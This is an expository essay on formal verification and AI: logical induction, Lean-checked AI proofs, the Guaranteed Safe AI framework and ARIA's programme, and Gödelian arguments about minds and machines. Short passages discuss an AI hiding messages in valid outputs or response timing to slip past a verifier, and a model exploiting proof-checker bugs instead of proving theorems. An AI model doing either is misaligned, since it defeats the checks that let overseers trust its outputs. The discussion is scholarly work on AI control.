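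Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016). It works like a market. Every sentence of a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for each share, and that price is the sentence's probability. The traders are programs that decide in polynomial time what to buy and sell. A separate program lists the system's theorems.

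*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction handles bets on sentences that the system can neither prove nor refute. Under the simplest rule, a share would pay when a proof of its sentence appears, so shares in such a sentence and in its negation would never pay anything. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares in every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. In each world, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so one share of each is always worth $1 in total. If the two prices did not approach a total of $1, a trader could profit from the difference.

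The algorithm guarantees that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It considers more traders each day and limits how much each could lose. It then combines their orders into those of one large trader and looks for prices at which this trader makes almost no profit in any world. The algorithm can lower the price of a share the trader wants to sell and raise the price of one it wants to buy, up to $1, where a buyer can no longer gain. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem ensures that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once.

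For example, suppose a program always returns an even number, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for each input n, but only with an extremely long proof. Suppose also that on infinitely many days n, the price of "the program returns an even number on input n" is below some fixed level, say 90 cents. A trader could buy on some of these days, wait for the proofs and gain at least 10 cents per share. By limiting how many shares it holds at once, it would risk only a fixed amount while its profits grew without limit. The guarantee rules this out, so the price on day n must approach $1. The algorithm therefore learns to predict the theorems long before anyone could prove them.

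The same reasoning applies to consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the probability on day n that none of its proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols reaches a contradiction approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of the full statement of consistency, which Peano arithmetic can't prove, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

This is a guarantee about the long run, like learning in the limit. We could replace the algorithm's prices for the first million days with random numbers and it would still satisfy the definition. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The number of possible worlds can double with each new sentence, so 100 sentences can produce about 10³⁰ of them. Logical induction shows that an algorithm can hold reasonable beliefs about unproved mathematics, but it doesn't justify trusting the probability a particular language model gives for a conjecture.

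### Unverified models, verified proofs

A language model can also supply a certificate for its answer, a proof that another program checks. In Lean, a programming language many mathematicians use to write such proofs, the proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, however often the model is wrong.

In November 2026, this method produced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about polynomials whose inputs are 0s and 1s and whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is the average squared change in the output when that input flips. For example, if the output is the average of ten inputs, flipping one changes it by 0.1, so each input has an influence of 0.01. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that if such a polynomial has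 degree at most d and output variance at least ε, some input has an influence of at least (ε/d)⁷. This bound is weak for the average of ten inputs, but earlier bounds that covered all such polynomials shrank exponentially as d grew. It follows that, for yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer doesn't need to read its input exponentially more times than a quantum computer does on most inputs.

David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, built a system in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. The system produced its first complete proof on the third day, with an exponent of 22 instead of 7. The models later reduced the exponent to 11 and then to 7, and Lean checked all three versions.

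Lean's certificate covers less than the whole paper. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports, citing the project's documentation, that a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original conjecture, and that one theorem relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalized. The certificate also doesn't show why the theorem is true. Within days, four experts who had studied the proof explained why in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which gives up some precision to make the main ideas clear.

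The largest of these proofs is of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after its release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. They could do this quickly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. They had to check that the code proved exactly that statement, but nobody had to read the 17 million lines.

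### What a Lean certificate covers

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warns in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that people must examine AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. He gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a different mistake in a statement could turn a hard theorem into an easy one.

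Sometimes a paper's formal code omits its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 papers whose code leaves out the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code included it. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code contains only a corollary and its proof.

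Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

The kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several kernels by different programmers, since these kernels are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

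Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations checked the Riemann proof with con-leche, a similar checker called con-ron and several others. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof that such a checker is sound has to assume something beyond the logic the checker implements. This rules out absolute certainty, but the remaining doubt is about a few general principles rather than 17 million lines of code.

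A certificate for a theorem may be no evidence that a written proof of it is correct. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. Lean checks only the version it receives, and a model that translates a faulty argument into Lean may repair it or prove the theorem another way.

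Programmers can use the same method for software if they can state exactly what the software should do. Lean's developers (2026) give the example of a program that compresses data. Their theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data up to a given size gives back the original. The theorem doesn't show that the compressed files are small, which would need a separate requirement.

For most tasks, nobody knows how to write such a theorem. There is no formal definition of a faithful translation or a helpful explanation, so a kernel has nothing to check. Whether a diagnosis is right depends on the patient's body, so it can't be proved from axioms alone. Engineers can sometimes certify one part of a task and test the rest. For example, they could prove that a medical program never recommends more than a set dose of a drug, and use trials to measure how often it recommends the right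 drug.

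## The specification and the model of the world on which a proof depends

Suppose engineers have proved that a medical program never recommends more than 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. A patient could still die if another medicine made a permitted dose dangerous. A 70-kilogram patient could also die if a nurse entered the weight in pounds, as 154, because the program could then recommend up to 770 milligrams when the limit should be 350. The proof could be correct in both cases, since it establishes only that the program meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. In the first case the specification allows a dangerous dose, and in the second an assumption about the input is false.

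### From pixels to harm

Local robustness requires that small changes to a photograph leave its label the same. This property is easy to state exactly. It involves only the network's numerical inputs and outputs, so a proof needs no assumptions about cameras or roads.

The robustness requirement falls short of what people want. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, even when the label is wrong. The requirement also leaves out ordinary changes to an image. If a camera moves slightly and a pattern of fine black and white stripes shifts by one pixel, every colour value can change by the largest possible amount, though people see the same pattern.

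The designers of a self-driving car want its network to recognise every stop sign. They cannot state this requirement formally, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a stop sign.

A requirement about a whole vehicle can be easier to state than one about its parts. "The aircraft does not collide" means that its distance from every other aircraft never falls below some limit, and distance has an exact definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even when they can't define what it means for its cameras to detect objects correctly.

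But a proof about collisions needs a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, each at 200 metres per second. When they are 10 kilometres apart, 25 seconds before they would meet, a warning system tells one pilot to climb. After a delay, the pilot climbs at 10 metres per second.

| Pilot's delay | Other aircraft | Height difference as they pass |
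|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | stays level | 200 metres |
| 12 seconds | stays level | 130 metres |
| 5 seconds | climbs in the same way | 0 metres |

If engineers assume that the pilot responds within 5 seconds and that the other aircraft holds a level course, they can prove that the two aircraft will pass at least 150 metres apart. If the pilot takes longer than 5 seconds, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks avoid this problem by covering only the advice the networks give for certain inputs, so they don't establish that two aircraft will miss each other.

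The requirement that "the system does no harm" also has no agreed formal statement. Dalrymple and colleagues cite attempts to define harm and causation mathematically, but they accept that people disagree about borderline cases. Even with an agreed definition, a proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a model of how each user will act on the advice and what will result. Proving the weaker claim that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require reading beliefs out of a neural network, which nobody can do reliably.

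Engineers can specify a measurable substitute for harm, but the substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. For example, the share of patients who return to hospital within a month is a reasonable sign of poor care, but a hospital could lower it by refusing to readmit patients. Goodhart's law describes this problem, and it means that the better a system is at finding ways to satisfy a specification, the more accurate the specification must be.

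### Bugs in verified software

Errors can remain in ordinary software after a proof. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues searched three formally verified distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified parts to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

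The proofs had therefore worked, and most of the remaining bugs were at the boundary between the verified code and its surroundings. For example, if a proof assumes that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the real network sometimes does, a verified program could make the same payment twice.

Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory changes only when the program changes it, but reading one row of a memory chip very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

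Verified software can still be much harder to attack. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It put verified components, such as the operating system kernel seL4, in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The main obstacle to wider use was the labour of writing proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the system.

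AI is removing that obstacle, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. If one model writes a program, its specification and the proof, a proof checker will reject a faulty proof but not a weak specification. The earlier sorting specification was weak in this way, because a program could meet it by always returning the empty list. A reviewer can detect such a weakness by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still meets the specification. AI can help with this too, for example by finding cases that one proposed specification allows and another rules out.

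### The case for provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI that is at least as capable as people. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and checking a proof takes little computation. They propose proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and hardware that runs only such code.

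Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. To prevent this, they propose a design program that would reject any molecule without a proof of safety, and a DNA synthesis machine and drones that would not start without one. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. They expect that the final programs will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

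Whether something is provably impossible depends on the specification and the assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A perfect proof that the missiles could not launch without the code would have given little protection.

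### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized this idea into a three-part framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the AI that produced it.

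Each component can be more or less rigorous:

| Component | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a model that experts have audited or derived from physics |
| Specification | the impressions of human judges | comprehensive safety rules in a formal language |
| Verifier | improvised tests | a proof, or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

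Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory, fewer than 0.4 per cent failed per decade.

The world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If a proof covers n steps and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the system meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to estimate ε separately, because it can't be derived from the proof.

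Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach makes its assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. The AI's own model may also be impossible for people to read.

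Even a model based on physics might need revision. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

### Criticisms and replies

Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in detail to two critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One, Andrew Dickson, wrote the LessWrong post that prompted Omohundro's claim about the completeness theorem. The other, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much.

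Dickson objects that the guarantees cover a simplified model, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers had verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the rover would land safely. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 10 or 49. A monitor can also compare the model with incoming data and switch to a more cautious controller if the two don't match.

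In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both true and informative. In the example of the two aircraft, engineers can still prove a height difference of 100 metres if the model allows the pilot any delay up to 15 seconds. If it also allows the other aircraft to climb or descend at up to 10 metres per second, they can't prove any difference at all. Whether a useful model exists therefore depends on how tightly engineers can limit what might happen. Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but this goes too far, since the guarantee depends on the model, which a monitor checks.

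Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Ammann answers that only exact predictions require this. If each aircraft's altimeter could be wrong by up to 20 metres, engineers can subtract 40 metres from the height difference they guarantee.

Dickson also complains that advocates promise failure rates of zero when they could at best provide estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice, because one can also prove an upper limit on a probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a component will overheat. A weaker kind of proof shows that an estimate will approach the right value with enough computation. As with learning in the limit, though, the proof may not show when the estimate is close.

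A limit on a probability is still only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car with two sensors, under a model that assumes they fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, the model predicts that both will fail together once in a million. But if fog causes every failure of both sensors, they always fail together, and the true rate is a thousand times higher.

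Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann responds that short periods may be enough if a simple backup controller can always take over. Suppose a car travels at up to 20 metres per second and can brake to a stop in 40 metres. Every second, a verifier checks that the road ahead is clear for at least 60 metres. If it is, the AI can drive for another second and still have at least 40 metres in which to stop. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes. Each check covers only one second of driving, but by induction the car never hits a stationary obstacle, as long as the sensors and brakes work as the model assumes.

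The critics and advocates disagree most sharply about biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had not proposed this. He described a machine that would provably make only the sequences a biosafety board had permitted. Their paper does refer to designs that are "provably safe for humans", so the list of permitted sequences is a more modest proposal. It is also far more practical, because the machine only has to compare sequences, but safety then depends on the board's judgement.

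Ammann suggests a more ambitious test for proving that a virus can't infect people. It would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. This would avoid simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. A virus that destroys wheat might pass, because the specification covers only human infection. Ammann accepts that the full system she envisages is beyond current capabilities.

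Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees about transformers, but their proposals don't require verifying the model, because the verifier checks what the AI proposes to do and not its weights.

A dangerous AI might still hide a message in an output that passes every check. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could carry information too.

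Some advocates would use AI only as a tool that solves specified problems. Hatfield-Dodds objects that general systems would outcompete such tools, and that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that a tool that accepts only formal problems and returns proven solutions could solve any problem people want solved. This would work only if people could state their problems formally, which they usually can't for the tasks language models do now. Omohundro concedes that small models on ordinary devices may soon be powerful enough to do harm, and wants secure infrastructure to contain them.

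Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs but thought it would help with models and specifications too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write both, and cited a benchmark of formal mathematics on which AI scores rose from 26 to 63 per cent in one year. AI has since produced the very large Lean proofs described in the previous section, so finding proofs is no longer the main obstacle, but this doesn't settle the disagreement about models and specifications.

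Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Her 2026 programme thesis still treats the problem as open, especially when a company wants to keep its design secret.

More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates call the approach feasible because it suits closed, well-understood domains, and important because advanced AI is dangerous in open ones. Ammann partly agrees. She does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and she excludes AI that could discover new physics. But she argues that the approach could still make power grids, supply chains and software much safer, which would leave a hostile AI with fewer targets. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it falls well short of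 Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee of control.

### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. He hoped to give AI the kind of safety assurances that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation (ARIA, 2024). The programme's central component was a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described as a system that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to check the actions of other AI systems.

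In April 2025, nine teams received funding to apply the method, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team wanted to coordinate millions of car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on Britain's power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the type of learning system involved, because it lacked safety guarantees.

ARIA had reserved £18 million of the programme's funding for an organisation that would develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled this part because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The money went instead to tools that help AI agents and people write models, specifications and proofs.

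In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page explains that the programme had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they had done so. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in her thesis that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports Dalrymple's view that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to control and mitigate the harm.

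ARIA gave up the original plan before anyone had built a complete gatekeeper for a physical system, so these changes don't show that the plan was technically impossible. But the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, of a useful guarantee about the physical world, is still missing. The existing projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

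ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much work. In 2025, Dalrymple suggested one possible demonstration, a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power or water network. According to the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, each team must state its assumptions and which attacks its proof covers. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break into every system they verify.

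## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

A consistent formal system such as Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, yet most mathematicians are sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), used this difference to argue that minds are not machines.

### Lucas's argument

A machine, as Lucas uses the word, has a fixed number of kinds of operation and starts from fixed assumptions. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, so the statements of arithmetic that the machine can establish are the theorems of some formal system. The machine may make random choices, but only between permitted steps. The argument then has five steps:

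1. Suppose a formal system F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that Lucas can establish.
2. Lucas can see that F is consistent.
3. If F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true, so Lucas can see that G is true.
4. A consistent F does not prove G.
5. Lucas can therefore establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition. Since F could be any formal system, no machine can do everything that his mind can.

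One response is to add G to the axioms, but the new system has its own Gödel sentence. A machine could also keep adding Gödel sentences forever. But a finite rule determines which sentences it adds, so the machine still corresponds to a single formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence too.

Lucas compares the argument to a game. The mechanist, who believes minds are machines, names a machine, and Lucas then names a sentence it can't prove. Turing had pointed out that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them at once. Lucas accepts this but replies that mechanism requires one particular machine to match his mind, and he can refute whichever one the mechanist chooses.

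### Can Lucas see that the system is consistent?

Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional that if F is consistent, G is true. As Salmon explains in *The Limits of Human Mathematics* (2001), F proves this conditional too. Lucas knows something the machine cannot prove only if he also knows that F is consistent.

People do know that some systems are consistent. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, points to Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which uses a stronger form of induction than Peano arithmetic allows. But a machine that works through the proofs of ZFC can also establish that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Lucas would have to establish the consistency of any system that might describe him.

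Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how much this could require. Suppose F is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a particular program never stops. If it were false, the program would stop, a step-by-step record of the run would give a proof of this in Peano arithmetic, and F would be inconsistent. If it is true, F is consistent. Knowing that F is consistent therefore requires knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote, eight years before the proof that Lean checked.

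For any program, we can construct a formal system that is consistent exactly when the program never stops, by adding the axiom that it never stops to the axioms of arithmetic. Someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. No machine can solve it, so anyone who assumes that people can is already assuming that people are not machines.

Lucas replies that he doesn't need to inspect the system, because he can ask the mechanist whether F proves its Gödel sentence, G. If it does, F is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so it is a poor model of a mind. If it doesn't, F must be consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove G too, and Lucas can conclude that G is true.

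But the mechanist may not know the answer. If she does and tells Lucas, he has learned from her that F is consistent, and a machine with the same information could draw the same conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out more generally that a system can learn from outside that it is consistent without contradiction. Gödel's theorem only prevents it from proving this with its own resources.

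### A machine that doesn't know which machine it is

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that Lucas is a machine but can't tell which one. Chalmers adds that nobody can discover their own formal system by introspection. Even if brain research revealed it, the system might be as complicated as the brain, and people might not be able to tell that it was consistent.

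Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, answered that his argument depends on the mechanist first specifying a machine. He later added that if the machine's description were enormous, other mathematicians and computers could help him study it. But mechanism is only the claim that some machine matches his mind. That could be true even if no mechanist can identify the machine, just as somebody committed an unsolved murder even if the police never find out who.

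The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1996) considers a hidden algorithm of this kind far-fetched. He argues that natural selection is unlikely to have produced an algorithm that can handle questions beyond standard set theory, because our ancestors never faced such questions. He also argues that mathematicians should be able to recognise their own axioms and rules as valid.

Chalmers replies that a program need not contain recognisable axioms and rules. We can always construct a formal system with the same theorems as the program, but its rules may be just as complicated. The neural networks that now prove open conjectures are programs of this kind, since nobody can tell from their weights how they find proofs. Natural selection could also have favoured a general ability to reason, as Penrose himself suggests, and he has no independent proof that such an ability can't be computed.

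Koellner describes theorems that make Benacerraf's point precise. They concern an idealised mathematician who knows Peano arithmetic and every truth of logic, draws every consequence of what she knows, and proves only truths. Whenever she can prove something, she can also prove that she can. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson determined which kinds of mechanism are compatible with these assumptions and some basic principles about truth:

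| Claim | Compatible? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what she can prove | yes |
| She can prove that some machine does this | yes |
| There is a particular machine that she can prove does this | no |

She could therefore know that she is a machine, but not which one. Koellner believes these assumptions include everything Lucas uses. If so, nobody can refute mechanism without further assumptions.

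### Inconsistent people and ideal mathematicians

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy. An inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people reject most statements and give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency by rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. He thinks such a machine would be irrational, because it would accept a rule of inference in one case and reject it in another only to avoid the conclusion.

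The fact that people don't assert absurdities such as 0 = 1 doesn't show that their principles are consistent. Gottlob Frege's set theory was inconsistent, but people could use it without drawing such conclusions because they had not noticed the contradiction. Lucas says that mathematicians would revise their axioms if arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent too. But they could be determined to remove contradictions without knowing whether there are any.

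Lucas also claims that Gödel's results would still apply to a machine that corrects its mistakes. They do apply to what the machine can prove, but not always to the answers it eventually settles on. For example, a machine that labels every formula unprovable until it finds a proof will eventually have the right label for each one, although no sound formal system can prove every true claim that a formula is unprovable. Such a machine would still fail on more complicated questions, but Lucas's argument would need changes to cover it.

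Chalmers prefers not to rely on human inconsistency to answer the argument. If the assumption that people are consistent were the argument's only flaw, no sound formal system could match people's ability in arithmetic, and he finds that implausible.

Penrose sets mistakes aside by considering what mathematicians could understand in principle. The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that actual people produce only a finite number of statements, and that some program can print any finite list. Penrose replied that this objection would undermine every physical theory, because a program could also print any finite set of observations. His reply is a good reason not to accept a mere list as an explanation of human thought, but it also means that the argument has to concern an idealised mathematician. The idealised mathematician in Koellner's theorems knows logical truths that contain more symbols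 than the observable universe has particles.

### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument that doesn't require anyone to see that F is consistent by studying it. Let "she is F" mean that F captures all the methods of proof available to an idealised mathematician. She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose she is F.
2. Her methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "she is F". That axiom is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
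3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. She has now proved a conditional: if she is F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. Since she is F, F proves this conditional as well.
5. F′ contains the axiom "she is F", so it proves its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts step 3. She is therefore not F.

In this argument, she needs to be certain only that her own methods are sound. Chalmers thinks it is much better than Lucas's argument, but he proves that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if she is not a machine.

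He constructs a sentence S that is equivalent to "she does not believe S". If she believed S, she would also believe that she believes it. But S implies that she does not believe S, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe S. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent. Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, used a similar sentence: "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose."

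The reasoning is close to Löb's theorem and does not require the assumption that an algorithm produces her beliefs. The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from her certainty that she is sound rather than from the assumption that she is F.

Penrose replied that her certainty need only cover statements that a particular program never stops. S does not have this form, so Chalmers's contradiction disappears. But Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, notes that Penrose's own argument also fails if its principles apply only to arithmetic. The axiom "she is F" and the conditional in step 4 are both about what she can prove, so neither is a statement of arithmetic alone. Without a restriction, Penrose needs the principles that whatever she can prove is true and that she can prove whatever an argument establishes. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed that these are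 inconsistent if they apply to every sentence, including those about what she can prove.

Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) examines Penrose's argument in a system called DTK, which lets sentences refer to their own truth and provability but restricts the principles governing both. The argument is invalid in DTK, which also can't prove or refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine.

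Other theories of truth give different results. In one of them, neither the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") nor its negation is true, so "the liar sentence or its negation" is not true either. Every formal system with ordinary logic proves this combined sentence, so if people prove only truths, they can't be such a system. The mind would differ from these machines by not accepting a basic law of logic. Stern presents this argument but finds it unconvincing, because it depends on a peculiarity of how the theory handles paradoxes.

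Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, prove a more limited result. If a formal system matches the mind on every statement of arithmetic, the mind knows some other statement that the system does not prove. They stress that this would not make the mind superior, because some machine might prove statements of arithmetic that people can't know. They also claim, incorrectly, that people could not know such a machine to be consistent. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. We know this system is consistent, but it proves a false statement, which nobody can know. Their reasoning works if "sound" replaces "consistent".

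### Physics that no computer could simulate

Penrose concludes that something in the brain must behave in a way no program can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a computer can calculate its predictions, though often very slowly. He therefore expects that a new theory uniting quantum and classical physics will be non-computable. He suggests that the relevant processes take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

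No experiment could show directly that nature is non-computable, since any finite set of results fits some program. Penrose replies that experiments cannot directly show determinism either, but physicists can test a theory in other ways and, if it succeeds, have reason to accept its mathematical consequences. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a theory to test, and Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that the non-computable theory he needed had yet to be discovered.

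Lucas, who doesn't share Penrose's hope for a physical theory of the mind, quotes an AI researcher's observation that no known physical process would let us build a device more powerful than a Turing machine. Chalmers also asks why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation does. He sees little reason to accept Penrose's claims about physics if the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail.

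### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, which philosophers call Gödel's disjunction: either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. He added that both could be true. The unsolvable problems would concern whole-number solutions of polynomial equations.

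Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the mind can prove. If the mind proves only truths, F is sound and therefore consistent. But F does not prove its own consistency, so the mind can't prove it either. The mind also can't prove that F is inconsistent, because that is false, so it can never settle whether F is consistent. The only alternative is that no formal system proves exactly what the mind can prove.

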